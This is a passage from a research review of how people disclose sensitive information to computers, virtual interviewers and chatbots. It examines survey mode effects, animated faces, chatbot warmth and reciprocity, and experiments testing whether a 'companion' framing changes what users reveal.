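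The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for drink, tobacco and drugs. For having been a victim of abuse or having attempted suicide it was 1.07, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. Among the American samples, where there were enough studies to look for patterns, the computer's advantage was larger for more sensitive behaviours. It was also larger when people answered alone, with Gnambs and Kaspar's model predicting a ratio of 1.61 for people by themselves and 1.18 for people in a group. The advantage fell during the 1990s and then partly recovered, which doesn't fit well with a steady fading of novelty.

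Gnambs and Kaspar left out every survey that tied answers to an identifiable person, because earlier research, including a 1999 meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues, had indicated that computers have an advantage only in anonymous surveys. This exclusion matters for chatbots because a companion app usually has an account behind it, often with an email address and a payment card. The woman with the gambling debt might be franker on a screen than on paper only if nobody can trace the answer to her.

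The effect also depends on the kind of question. Richman and colleagues studied personality and social desirability scales, on which people rate themselves, and found only a small and mostly insignificant difference between computer and paper. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* reports three later meta-analyses of self-description, covering social desirability, the main personality traits and psychological symptoms, with an overall effect of 0.01. These results are consistent with the 1.19. Someone who denies using heroin may be hiding a fact that could hurt him, which isn't true of someone who claims on a questionnaire never to regret a decision. Using a computer seems to help mainly when the questions are about concrete, discreditable facts.

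Admissions are not necessarily true. Gnambs and Kaspar mention a study that checked reports of drug use against biological samples and found that answers given on a computer were somewhat more accurate than those given on paper. They also discuss work in which anonymity led people to report more bad behaviour but less accurately, perhaps because they could not be held accountable for their answers. Of the four measures of disclosure, a computer can therefore do well on amount and intimacy, while its effect on truthfulness remains uncertain.

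To explain why people disclose more on a screen than on paper, even when the same researchers read both, Gnambs and Kaspar point to survey experiments in which people judged the two equally anonymous but considered the computer more confidential. Anonymity meant that researchers could not connect an answer to a name, and confidentiality meant that people who mattered to the respondent would not see it. This is close to the distinction between vertical and horizontal privacy, with the computer's advantage being in horizontal privacy. A parent or classmate can read a paper form left on a desk, while an answer on a screen disappears when the next question appears, although the institution has the answer in both cases.

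### Adding a face, a name or a voice

If people disclose more to a computer because it doesn't seem like a person, giving it human features could reduce what they disclose. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001), in *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, noted that CASA research and survey findings seemed to contradict each other on this point. CASA researchers had reported that slight human touches, such as a gendered voice, triggered social behaviour. Yet survey respondents who heard recorded human voices through headphones still admitted to more than respondents questioned by interviewers.

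In a web survey that 3,047 people completed, a third of the respondents saw a photograph of a male researcher with a friendly message from him at several points, a third saw a female researcher, and a third saw the study's logo. Half of each group got a chatty version that used their names and the first person and occasionally repeated their earlier answers to them. The other half got impersonal wording.

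Tourangeau and colleagues scored embarrassing answers on a scale from 0 to 7. Respondents got a point for each admission, such as using cocaine, drinking almost daily, being well overweight or not having voted. The averages were 3.27 with the logo, 3.21 with the man's photograph and 3.31 with the woman's. Chatty wording produced an average of 3.30 and impersonal wording 3.27. With groups this large, a true difference of much more than 0.2 points is unlikely. Combining a photograph with chatty wording made no detectable difference either.

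The photographs did not change what respondents confessed, but respondents had not simply ignored them. Those who saw the woman gave slightly more feminist answers to questions about the roles of men and women than those who saw the man. Tourangeau and colleagues suspect that the picture brought the topic to mind and that politeness had little to do with it.

They considered whether laboratory students might be unusually sensitive to such cues, but the students in their own sample responded much like everyone else. They could not rule out that laboratory volunteers, knowing they are in an experiment, look for whatever the experimenter has changed. People filling in a web survey at home or using an app have no such reason to notice a photograph, so the null result deserves some weight in thinking about products.

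Faces that move and talk have had more effect. Weisband and Kiesler describe an experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which people answered a computer "counselor" that was either a talking face or plain text. They revealed less to the face and liked it less. Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, randomly assigned 158 students to answer open-ended questions from a recorded voice, an animated interviewer with a humanlike face, or a human. Trained judges scored the answers for disclosure, and the students rated their own disclosure. Students disclosed more to the voice than to the two interviewers with faces, taken together. Disclosure to the animated interviewer and the human did not differ significantly.

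*Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* describes a tighter comparison with 235 people. In every version, participants heard the same person ask the questions, and the animated interviewers copied that person's facial movements. On most of the questions the researchers examined, people disclosed more to the voice alone than to the live interviewer or the animations.

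The researchers had picked those ten questions because answers to the voice and to the live interviewer already differed on them. This biases the comparison with the animations, because a question was more likely to be picked if the voice group happened to answer it unusually frankly, and those same answers were then compared with the ones given to the animations. An animated face therefore probably reduces frankness less than this comparison suggests, though Pickard and Roster found a similar pattern in a study with no apparent problem of this kind.

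In *Innovative accounting interviewing*, Pickard, Schuetzler and colleagues found that employees were 21 to 32 per cent more likely to admit breaking their employer's internal controls to an animated interviewer than to a human one, even when the human was an experienced interviewer. The difference in subject may explain why the students showed no such gap, since a human interviewer might visibly disapprove of a breach of company rules or tell someone about it.

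People confided readily in the human voice used in these experiments, so humanlikeness in general can't be what makes people hold back. An animated face seems to look at the user and react, which may suggest that someone is forming an opinion. Most conversation with a chatbot happens in text, and a companion with only a name and a few lines of backstory is closer to the voice or the photograph than to the talking counselor. These studies give little reason to expect such a companion to inhibit anyone. Adding an animated character to it may lose the provider some of the candour that the companion label was supposed to bring.

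### Nobody to judge

The rival explanation to CASA is that people hold back because they fear being judged, and relax when nobody present can judge them. Weisband and Kiesler argue that when social cues such as facial expressions are missing, people worry less about evaluation and feel less need to look good. If so, each step that makes a chatbot more social should bring back some of the worry.

CASA is consistent with all the results about faces, because the social rules that people apply to computers include keeping up appearances as well as confiding in those who confide in them. The two accounts make different predictions about a machine with hardly any social cues. People should disclose less to it if they need someone to confide in, and more if they only need to avoid being judged.

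In Omarzu's model of disclosure, people weigh an expected benefit against a risk. A plain form removes the listener, which lowers both the risk of embarrassment and the chance of comfort. A sympathetic interviewer offers comfort at some risk. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, argue that a virtual interviewer can offer both comfort and safety, since it can nod, ask follow-up questions and express sympathy with no person in the room.

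A companion label might work the same way if users expect a friend to forgive them, or it might undo the effect. People care more about a friend's good opinion than a stranger's, which is a reason to hide a gambling debt from a friend. If users take "companion" to mean someone whose respect they could lose, the label raises both the risk and the benefit of disclosing, and could either increase or decrease disclosure.

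The longer people have known a virtual character, the more they may fear losing its respect. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in a paper on clinical interviews, cite a study of an automated health program in which patients who dealt with a virtual human gave more flattering accounts of themselves over time, while those who used a text-based system gave less flattering ones. Nearly all the experiments on faces lasted a single session, whereas companion apps depend on people coming back.

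### One interviewer with two descriptions

Studies that compare a person with a machine usually change dozens of things at once. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues kept the machine the same and changed what people believed about it. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to talk with a virtual woman on a screen. She began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, then asked about sleep and other symptoms. She nodded, and said she was sorry when she heard bad news.

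The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the conversation. They told the others that the interviewer was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose her lines from a recorded set. They told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity and that nobody would be in the room with them. In each group, a human operator actually controlled some of the interviews and software controlled the rest.

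Afterwards, participants who believed software was in control reported less fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on a questionnaire about how hard people try to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Who was actually in control made no detectable difference to either score. Gratch and colleagues report an effect of 0.75 standard deviations for fear, but the averages and standard errors beside it imply about 0.38. The effect on impression management was 0.37 and only just reached significance.

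Gratch and colleagues dropped 85 recruits, mostly for giving the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer, which left two groups of 77. These exclusions weaken the experiment because random assignment makes groups comparable only if they stay as assigned. For instance, the people who didn't believe that a person controlled the interviewer may have been more confident with technology than those who didn't believe that software did. Removing both could leave groups that differed before the interviews began.

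Both outcomes also came from questionnaires, and a person who feels safe may still say little. Lucas and colleagues report that, in a 2014 paper on the same comparison, people disclosed more personal details when they thought the interviewer was automated. That result is closer to a measure of behaviour, and it agrees with participants' unprompted comments. One participant, who had been told that a person was controlling the interviewer like a puppet, complained about the people listening in: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

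Shechtman and Horowitz also kept the partner's behaviour constant and varied whether people believed the partner was human. That belief made people more sociable in their experiment, whereas here it made them wary.

Believing that the other party was human meant something different in each experiment. Shechtman and Horowitz's students thought they were discussing survival gear with a fellow student. Nothing in the task could shame them, and they had reason to be pleasant to their partner. Participants in the clinical interview thought that a staff member they had never met would watch them describe their symptoms and reply with recordings. She could form an opinion of them but had no chance of becoming a friend.

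Believing that a partner is human can give people both more to gain and more to lose by talking, and which matters more depends on the topic and the role. The measures exaggerate the contrast between the two studies' results, because one team counted sociable remarks and the other asked about fear. Neither team tested an embarrassing subject with a human partner whom participants had reason to like, which would be the closest human equivalent of a companion chatbot.

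Calling a chatbot a companion does not necessarily make users think a person is watching, so the clinical result gives no particular reason to expect them to confide less in a companion than in an assistant. The result does suggest that they would confide less if they began to imagine the company's staff reading their messages.

### Answers that go on file

The United States military screens soldiers returning from war with a questionnaire, the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which goes into their health records. Lucas and colleagues explain that soldiers believe a positive result could keep them from getting certain jobs or a security clearance. They cite research in which soldiers who filled in the same checklist anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official screening found.

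Those figures are much larger than the 1.19 for computers compared with paper. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but people can evidently hold back a great deal when they expect whoever reads an answer to act on it, however they are asked.

Lucas and colleagues also used the screening to test a virtual interviewer. In 2013 they recruited 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had spent a year in Afghanistan, and kept 24 after technical failures. Each soldier answered three yes-or-no questions about nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard, which are symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They answered both on the official form and on a confidential version at a computer. Then a virtual interviewer worked the same questions into a longer conversation, after the researchers promised that nobody was watching and that the recording would stay with the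 research team.

The soldiers reported more symptoms to the virtual interviewer than on either the official form or the confidential one. The comparison with the confidential form is more interesting because answers from neither that form nor the interview would reach their records. Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference to the rapport the interviewer built by listening and sympathising. A second, larger group, which included veterans, showed a similar difference that was not statistically significant.

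With 24 soldiers, any of three factors besides rapport could account for a good part of the difference. The soldiers always completed the confidential form before the interview, so they had already admitted or considered the symptoms once. The researchers also reworded the questions slightly to fit them into a conversation. And a person talking about bad nights can mention in passing a nightmare that he would not have ticked a box for.

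The study's design is close to what is needed to test whether people still disclose more to an inviting listener when they know an institution will have their answers.

| | Questionnaire | Virtual interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers go on the military record | Official screening | No group |
| Answers stay with the researchers | Confidential version | Interview about the same symptoms |

The untested condition, in which the sympathetic interviewer belongs to the organisation that keeps the record, most resembles a companion app. Soldiers might have kept confiding in her as if they had forgotten the record. They might equally have answered her as they answered the official form, which would mean that rapport made no difference once the consequences were real. Lucas and colleagues had no reason to test this condition, since they wanted soldiers to get help. Companies with companion products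 create it every day, but without comparison groups and with vaguer consequences than a lost clearance.

### Whom the user has in mind

In an experiment published in 2000, Sundar and Nass tested source orientation, or whom people take a computer's messages to come from. They told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the programmer behind it, while the computer behaved the same way for both. The two groups responded differently. Mentioning the programmer should have made no difference if people normally respond to the programmer anyway, so Sundar and Nass concluded that people ordinarily respond to the machine itself.

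The finding supports CASA, but it is weaker evidence about disclosure because it concerns messages users receive from the computer rather than information they give it. A user can treat the companion as the speaker and still see the company as taking notes, much as a caller to a bank chats with the clerk while knowing that the line is recorded. The experiment also hints that a reminder might work, because if mentioning the programmer changes people's responses, they did not already have the people behind the machine in mind and can be prompted to think of them.

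The photographs in the web survey also reminded respondents who would receive their answers. One of the two kinds of face was, in effect, Tourangeau's, and his version of the message gave his name, said he was one of the investigators and thanked respondents for taking part in his study. Even with such a clear reminder, people admitted as much in their answers about cocaine as people who saw a logo.

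That is some evidence against the idea that naming the recipient is enough to make people withhold information, but it is weak evidence about companies. Respondents in the logo group also knew they were answering a study, so the photograph only added a face to an institution they already knew about. A university researcher who wants statistics is also a fairly harmless recipient. The soldiers were dealing with an organisation that could change their careers, and they withheld most of what they would have said anonymously.

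Timing probably matters as well. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique for people who read poorly, in which an interviewer asks the question aloud and the respondent marks the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than when they tell the interviewer, even though they know somebody will open the envelope. Someone who reads the answer later, elsewhere, seems to inhibit honesty less than a listener who hears it immediately.

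Most of what a provider does with a conversation resembles the envelope. It stores the text, and software or an employee may look at it at some point. On this evidence, a notice that conversations are stored might change little, because users have probably already discounted such a distant reader. A notice that a member of staff may be reading this conversation would be closer to the puppet story and might cause the same unease. A notice about consequences, such as the company using what people tell it to choose advertisements, would be closer to the soldiers' official form. If an experiment tested only the storage notice and found no effect, we would learn little about the other two.

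None of these researchers tested whether people disclose less to a conversational chatbot when reminded which company runs it. A test of the extra framing effect would also need to make this comparison for both a companion and an assistant. Judging by the closest evidence, the plausible effects of a reminder range from almost none, as with the investigator's photograph, to suppressing most of what people would otherwise disclose, as with the threat of a military record.

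Weisband and Kiesler thought computer forms might need stronger language than paper ones to convey the same level of risk, and that rewording the usual notices might still not be enough. Their example was the computer scientists, who disclosed more than anyone even though they knew exactly where their answers were going. People can get used to a warning as they get used to the risk, so a line above the text box may have little effect after a few weeks. Weisband and Kiesler also mention six assistants at the William Morris talent agency who had emailed one another about their bosses and about how to get out of extra work. The assistants lost their jobs when the messages went to an administrator by mistake.

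## Experiments that change how warmly the chatbot behaves

To determine how much a companion label adds to disclosure, researchers need to know how much a friendly manner produces on its own. The most relevant experiments keep the chatbot's description the same and change how warmly it behaves.

In experiments, researchers have made chatbots reply more attentively, write more like a person, or talk about themselves. Companion products usually combine warmth with self-disclosure by the chatbot, although self-disclosure is not strictly a form of warmth. Only some of these experiments measured what people revealed. Others asked people how willing they would be to reveal something, or measured only how much they liked the chatbot.

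### Attentive replies

In *A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025), a social robot asked people nine questions from a set designed to make strangers feel closer. It first asked whether they would like to be famous. Later it asked for their most terrible memory, and whose death in the family would disturb them most.

The analysis covered 60 adults, each randomly assigned to one of three versions of the robot. The plain version only asked the questions. The second also used backchannels, which are short sounds of attention such as "oh wow" or "oh no", while the person was speaking, chosen to suit the mood of the story. The most attentive version used backchannels and then responded to each answer with a sympathetic paraphrase, but was instructed not to ask anything further.

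People said much more to the attentive robot. The median participant produced 249 utterances with the plain version, about 500 with the version that used backchannels, and about 626 with the version that also paraphrased. These "utterances" are probably words, since 249 utterances would be nearly 28 for each of the nine questions. Only the difference between the plain version and the version that also paraphrased was statistically significant.

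People's answers were not clearly more intimate with the more attentive robots. A language model, which the researchers checked against two human raters, scored each answer from 1 to 3 for the information, thoughts and feelings it revealed. The median score for feelings was 1.44 with the plain robot, 1.62 with backchannels, and 1.76 with both backchannels and paraphrases. None of the three scores differed significantly across the groups. When Tran and colleagues tested for a steady rise from the plainest robot to the most attentive, they found one for information (p = 0.049) and feelings (p = 0.046), but not for thoughts. Neither result would remain significant after correcting for the three tests.

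The experiment was also too small to show that depth stayed the same. If attentive listening really raised depth by half a standard deviation, a comparison between two groups of 20 would miss it about two times in three.

An assistant can apparently get much longer answers by seeming to pay attention, even when people don't feel close to it. People rated the most attentive version of the robot a better listener than the plain one (3.4 against 2.45 on a four-point scale), but they did not find it detectably more empathetic. The median on the closeness scales was 2 out of 7 for every version.

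A chatbot may not need to follow what people say to get them to disclose more. Tran and colleagues cite an experiment in which Amazon's Alexa drew more disclosure by making sounds of attention, or backchannels, at partly random moments. But in their own study, one participant whose robot used only backchannels found its comments awkward and thought it wasn't really paying attention.

### Writing like a person

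Marketing researchers use the term "conversational human voice" for a natural, personal way of writing that makes a company sound less corporate. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) closely repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write this way. The style again increased social presence (the sense of being with another social being), which in turn improved attitudes to the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm people found the chatbot.

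The study measured impressions, so it isn't direct evidence about disclosure. It does show that friendlier messages don't always make users find a chatbot detectably warmer. Experimenters who compare a warm assistant with a cool one therefore have to check that users noticed the difference.

Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, asked people to imagine using a chatbot and report how inclined they would be to give it information. The researchers varied how human the chatbot looked and whether its wording was human-like or mechanical. People said they were more inclined to disclose when the wording was human-like, partly because it made them feel more secure. They also said they were more inclined to disclose when the wording matched the picture. The researchers' explanation is that a human face leads users to expect human conversation, and users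 judge the chatbot less favorably when that expectation is violated.

An earlier website study by Sah and Peng (2015), which Chen and colleagues summarise, is consistent with the finding about wording but not the one about matching. In that study, human-like language encouraged people to disclose, while human-like images discouraged them by making them more conscious of how they appeared to others. Combining the two made no significant difference. If both studies are right about wording, style is a safer way than appearance for a provider to encourage disclosure, although one study measured only what people thought they would do.

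Cox and Ooi's 2022 study, also in Chen and colleagues' review, found that a formal style may encourage people to disclose sensitive health information to a chatbot. Perhaps people expect anyone who handles medical details to sound professional, and see chattiness as careless. This doesn't show that warmth reduces disclosure, since a doctor can be both formal and kind. But an experimenter who makes a chatbot warmer by making it more casual may be changing two things with opposite effects on disclosure.

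The evidence on pictures is mixed. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* describes an experiment in which 178 people answered a text chatbot represented by a stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. People who saw the photo gave longer and more detailed answers, most clearly when the chatbot asked about their greatest fear. The photo had less effect on whether people dodged questions. About 15 per cent of the people who saw the robot skipped a question or gave an empty answer, compared with 12 per cent for the circle and 10 per cent for the photo, or roughly ten, six and six people.

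Tourangeau and colleagues' much larger web survey found that a photograph of the investigator made no difference to what people admitted. The two results are compatible, because that survey mostly asked for facts, such as whether someone had used cocaine, that people could give by ticking a box. People can answer an open question about fear at length, so a face could affect how much they say. Even so, Chen and colleagues list Lee and Lee's study of therapy chatbots, in which a more human profile picture made people like the chatbot more without significantly changing what they disclosed.

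### Replacing a form with a conversation

Businesses have tested conversational style on real customers, though they usually ask for something much less personal than a fear. In *From web forms to chatbots*, Adam and Benlian studied websites that ask visitors for an email address while helping them make decisions, such as which product to buy. They varied whether the site asked for information through a form or in the style of a chatbot, and whether it first gave visitors some information to encourage them to reciprocate. A randomised field experiment with 386 people and an online follow-up with 182 found evidence that each change affected disclosure, as did the two combined. Social presence and privacy concerns accounted for part of the effect.

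Adam and Klumpe (2019), in *ONBOARDING WITH A CHAT*, ran a larger field experiment with 2,095 visitors to a German startup's website. Visitors were more likely to disclose information when the requests came as a conversation. They were also more likely to disclose it when the platform provided information about itself, and this effect was stronger in the conversational version.

Here the platform disclosed information about itself without posing as a friend, so reciprocity can benefit a business even when people know they are dealing with one. But an email address is among the least intimate things a person can disclose, and visitors to a startup's website expect to give one when they sign up. The experiment doesn't show that a bank could get customers to talk about their marriages by first describing its own history.

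Conversation can also make people say less. Sachdeva, Kim and Dennis (2024), in *Taking the Chat out of Chatbot?*, found that people wrote shorter and poorer product reviews when a chatbot collected them than when a web form did. A review isn't self-disclosure, but the result suggests a chat window can encourage brief replies. In two studies by Sohn, Siemon and Morana, simply having a live chat on a website reduced how much visitors later disclosed there. Visitors disclosed a narrower range of information when a human staffed the chat than when AI ran it, which fits the evidence that people hold back when somebody might judge them.

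When conversation does increase disclosure, the reason may be that it is engaging rather than warm. In Penn State's account of a study of interactive apps, lead author Jiaqi Agnes Bao says the back-and-forth is so engaging that users "forget that they need to be vigilant". An assistant that answers tax questions holds people's attention in the same way, so this mechanism would increase disclosure to both assistants and companions.

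### Three weeks with a chatbot that confides

After Moon's experiment on computers that gave facts about themselves, researchers studied chatbots that said more personal things. Lee, Yamashita and colleagues (*I Hear You, I Feel You*, 2020) had 47 students at a Japanese university talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day over three weeks.

Every student kept a journal with the chatbot and, every other day, answered two sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them. The chatbot gave everyone the same neutral replies in these parts of the conversation. The groups differed in the small talk between the journaling and the questions. With one group, the chatbot shared feelings, thoughts and experiences in some depth. With another, it kept its remarks general. The third group had no small talk.

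The students who heard the chatbot's deeper confidences wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions, and those who had no small talk wrote the shortest. Both groups that had small talk revealed more about their feelings than the group without it, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Factual disclosure did not differ significantly among the three groups, averaging 1.42 on a scale from 1 to 3 without small talk, 1.56 with general remarks and 1.65 with deeper confidences.

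Some of the benefit could therefore come from chatting of any kind. The fairest test of self-disclosure compares the two groups that had small talk, and between them the chatbot's deeper self-disclosure reliably increased only the length of students' answers. The results may also be less certain than reported. Lee and colleagues treated the question as a random effect, but if they did not also account for repeated answers from the same student, their analysis overstated the amount of independent evidence.

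Lee and colleagues' design partly addresses one doubt about Moon's experiment, that people may only have copied the computer's example. Their chatbot confided in students during small talk, but not when it asked its sensitive questions. Students might still have picked up a general sense of how frank to be, but they had no model answer to copy.

The differences in depth also took time to appear, so most of them would not have shown up in a single session. The groups revealed their thoughts to about the same depth in the first week and began to differ from about the ninth day. A similar gap in how deeply they revealed their feelings widened after the eleventh day.

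All three groups had heard that the chatbot's background came from a human counsellor, so even the control chatbot had a suggested role. But most students who had no small talk with it said it felt like talking to a stranger, while most of the others compared it to a counsellor. In the Stanford teammate study, a sentence about the relationship made identical text seem friendlier. Here, the chatbot's manner changed what relationship people thought they had with it. Users may come to see a warm assistant as something like a companion, which would shrink the added effect of calling it one.

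The students knew that the research team would receive their conversations. Several said in interviews that this did not make them uncomfortable, and one said that while answering a question about sex, they felt they were facing only the chatbot. These comments are consistent with students thinking of the chatbot as the listener and the institution as a distant reader. But a university team studying well-being is easy to trust, and the researchers did not compare these students with others who didn't know the team would receive their conversations.

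### Disclosing more to an agent people like less

Park, in *Effects of Self-disclosing Agents*, thought Moon's computer had been an odd confidant because it talked in the third person about things like its own speed. Park's agent was an on-screen character called Clora, who spoke in the first person, as if she had a human life. For half of the 100 Korean students in the analysis, Clora talked about things like films and browsing the web. For the other half, she admitted to things like forgetting to hand in a friend's paperwork, which made the friend miss a competition, and lying about the reason. Each student then wrote about themselves on three topics chosen from a list.

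| | Clora's shallow messages | Clora's deep messages |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the student's own messages (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Liking for Clora (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Trust in Clora (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Expected closeness to Clora (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Students who read the deep messages revealed more intimate things, by about half a standard deviation, but liked and trusted Clora less. When Park made Clora's messages almost four times as long, students wrote about 28 per cent more, and their opinion of Clora did not change.

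These results suggest that how much people like a chatbot is a poor measure of how much they disclose to it. Researchers who measured only how people felt about Clora would have concluded that confessing to a lie was bad design, although the confession drew out more personal information. The results also count against the idea that people confide because they feel close. Students seem to have followed a rule of matching what they had heard, even with a character who made a poor first impression.

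Park suggests that very deep disclosure suits a designer who only wants information quickly, but that a good relationship might yield more in the long run. The experiment can't test the long-run claim because each student spent only about 40 minutes on it.

Reciprocity may also affect the accuracy of what users disclose, which few of these experiments examined. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo built two chatbots that asked students the same questions about academic stress, one of which shared its own worries first. Stress levels assessed from conversations with that chatbot came within a point of a standard questionnaire 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the chatbot that shared nothing. The questionnaire also relies on what students say about themselves, so the closer match shows greater consistency but doesn't establish that the students were more truthful.

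### When confiding backfires

In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with an industrial robot arm. Fifty people sorted plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes while the arm sorted pipes beside them and made conversation. The arm kept personal remarks to a minimum with half of them and drew on invented experiences with the other half, including supposed conversations with other people.

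People working with the more forthcoming robot disclosed less. The odds that a remark would be more revealing were about 37 per cent lower, and afterwards these people also reported having disclosed less. Both groups used about the same number of words.

The gap seems to come from what people volunteered, since Pineda and colleagues found that it narrowed when the robot's words had prompted the reply. If their model used unprompted remarks as the baseline, as such models usually do, the estimated gap and the estimated narrowing almost cancel out for prompted replies. That would mean the robot's personal disclosures discouraged people from volunteering personal remarks but did not make them more guarded when it asked them something.

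The interviews suggest several reasons. Some people found it pointless to swap personal details with a machine that has none. Others did not notice that the robot was sharing anything about itself, which is understandable, since only 7 per cent of its remarks counted as highly personal. One person stopped talking after realising that the robot, which passed on what others had told it, would probably repeat their words to another worker.

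That last reason concerns horizontal privacy, and it makes the result less surprising, because the robot had shown that it couldn't keep a secret. That would discourage people from confiding in a human colleague too. Most companion personas talk about an invented life and don't repeat what other users have said, so the finding may not apply to them. Another participant, who had the less forthcoming robot, raised the vertical concern that a complaint about the boss might become accessible to the boss. The workplace setting probably made both risks easier to imagine.

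Offering information can also have no effect on how much people disclose. In *Disclosure decisions*, Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues gave 1,276 people in Britain an 18-question web questionnaire on matters such as drug use, illness and sexual partners. People could decline to answer any question. Some saw a relevant reason before each question, and others saw an irrelevant fact, such as that the company operated in 17 countries. People answered 93.3 per cent of the questions when they saw reasons, 90.9 per cent when they saw irrelevant facts and 92.0 per cent when they saw neither.

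Giving reasons led people to answer about a quarter of a question more, out of 18. That gain is uncertain because the reported significance tests fit the averages poorly, with a gap of 1.3 points coming out as borderline and a gap of 1.1 points as far from significant. A reason also tells people why the question matters, so it could get them to answer without making them feel obliged. The order of the questions mattered more than the prefaces did. People answered 93.9 per cent of the questions when the mild ones came first and 89.8 per cent when the most invasive ones did.

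All participants were told that the questions came from an organisation whose main business was acquiring personal information, yet they answered more than nine in ten questions. The organisation was fictional, the researchers stressed that answers were anonymous, and everyone saw the same description, so the study can't show whether the description put anyone off. But with so few questions left unanswered, a friendly manner may have little room to increase the number people answer.

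Two recent studies tested more elaborate confidences from chatbots but did not measure what users disclosed. *AI with Friends?* (Jeong and Jung, 2025) reports a randomised field experiment with several thousand users of a commercial character-chat platform in South Korea. The characters' messages mentioned an "acquaintance", a "friend" or a "close friend". Early results show that these mentions increased engagement, mainly by making the conversation more intense once a user had replied. Mentioning a closer friend did not consistently work better, and the effect did not vary systematically with the depth of the user's existing relationship with the character. More conversation gives users more opportunity to disclose, but the extra messages could equally have been questions about the character's friend.

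Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, matched the chatbot's life story to the user's worry. A computer science student anxious about jobs might talk to a character who had struggled to get into AI research. Among the 170 people in the analysis, this chatbot received higher rapport ratings than one with no persona, and one that made brief, generic remarks about itself fell in between. The people with the tailored persona had also picked it from five options, which may have made them like it more. The study measured rapport and user experience, and Park's results show that disclosure may not have risen with them.

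### The size of the baseline

No single figure can serve as the warmth baseline, partly because the effects differ so much from one measure to another. The length of people's answers changed most. Park's longer messages drew 28 per cent more text, and the most attentive version of Tran and colleagues' robot drew about two and a half times as much speech as the plain one. The clearest gain in depth was Park's half a standard deviation, which came from confessions rather than kindness. Tran and colleagues' results are compatible with either a similar gain from attentive listening or none. The share of people who answered a question at all changed by only a point or two in the British questionnaire, and Pineda and colleagues' robot made people less forthcoming.

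A comparison between a companion and a terse assistant could therefore show a sizeable gap even if the label did nothing, especially if the researchers measured disclosure by word count. The sample also has to be large enough. If a label raised disclosure by a fifth of a standard deviation, an experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. That is more people than Tran, Lee, Park and Pineda and their colleagues analysed in their four studies combined.

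The effects also depend on what the chatbot asks. Lee and colleagues' confiding chatbot drew longer answers than the more reserved one on sensitive questions, but not in the daily journal, and the photo in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* worked best on the question about fear. A friendly manner may make little difference to things people would tell anyone. On very sensitive subjects, people can have other expectations of a chatbot, such as a formal style in health chats. If companion and assistant labels are tested only on hobbies and favourite films, a null result would be little evidence about whether the labels affect what people disclose about gambling debts.

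Disclosure can rise or fall over time. In Lee and colleagues' study, the gap between the groups on sensitive questions appeared in the second week, but journal entries became shorter and revealed less feeling after about ten days, even with the confiding chatbot.

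## Experiments that change only the stated relationship

A friendly manner can get people to say much more, at least by word count. A test of the companion label therefore has to keep the chatbot's manner the same and change only its stated relationship to the user. Few researchers have tried this, and most of those who did also changed something else in the same few sentences, such as what the chatbot would remember or what it was for. They usually asked people how they felt about disclosing and did not examine what they disclosed.

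### A companion that remembers and a stranger that forgets

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, came closest to changing only the stated relationship. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed data from the 127 who completed two conversations about a day apart. For 64 of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly companion" that would get to know them and remember what they shared. For the other 63, it introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would forget the conversation, which it said would help it stay free of judgement.

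In one conversation, the chatbot asked about loneliness, including whether any lost or broken relationships still caused pain. In the other, it asked about books, exercise, music and cooking. Half of the participants got the emotional questions first. The companion and the stranger asked the same questions, and a language model wrote replies acknowledging participants' answers. A typical conversation took three minutes.

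People reported feeling more comfortable answering the emotional questions with the stranger (5.98 out of 7) than with the companion (5.53), a gap of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. For the questions about hobbies, the two ratings were almost the same. People also said they had been about equally honest with both, but they rated their honesty so highly (about 6.5 out of 7) that a difference would have been hard to detect.

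Most of the gap in comfort came from people who got the emotional questions on the first day. They averaged 5.92 with the stranger and 5.20 with the companion. People who had already talked about hobbies averaged 6.04 with the stranger and 5.87 with the companion, and the difference was not significant. Several people who talked to the companion said that starting with easy topics had helped them open up, or would have.

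That explanation is plausible, since people usually get to know each other in the same order, but the numbers don't establish it. Only one of the two gaps was significant, yet by a rough calculation they could easily differ this much by chance. The first-day result would also not be significant after a strict correction for the six outcomes Cox and colleagues tested.

Answer length was the only measure of what people did rather than how they felt. On the emotional questions, they wrote an average of 73 words to the companion and 86 to the stranger, which was not a significant difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 30 words fewer for the companion to 3 words more. People may have written much less to the companion or about the same amount, but they probably didn't write much more. Cox and colleagues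 did not read the answers, so the shorter ones could have been more intimate.

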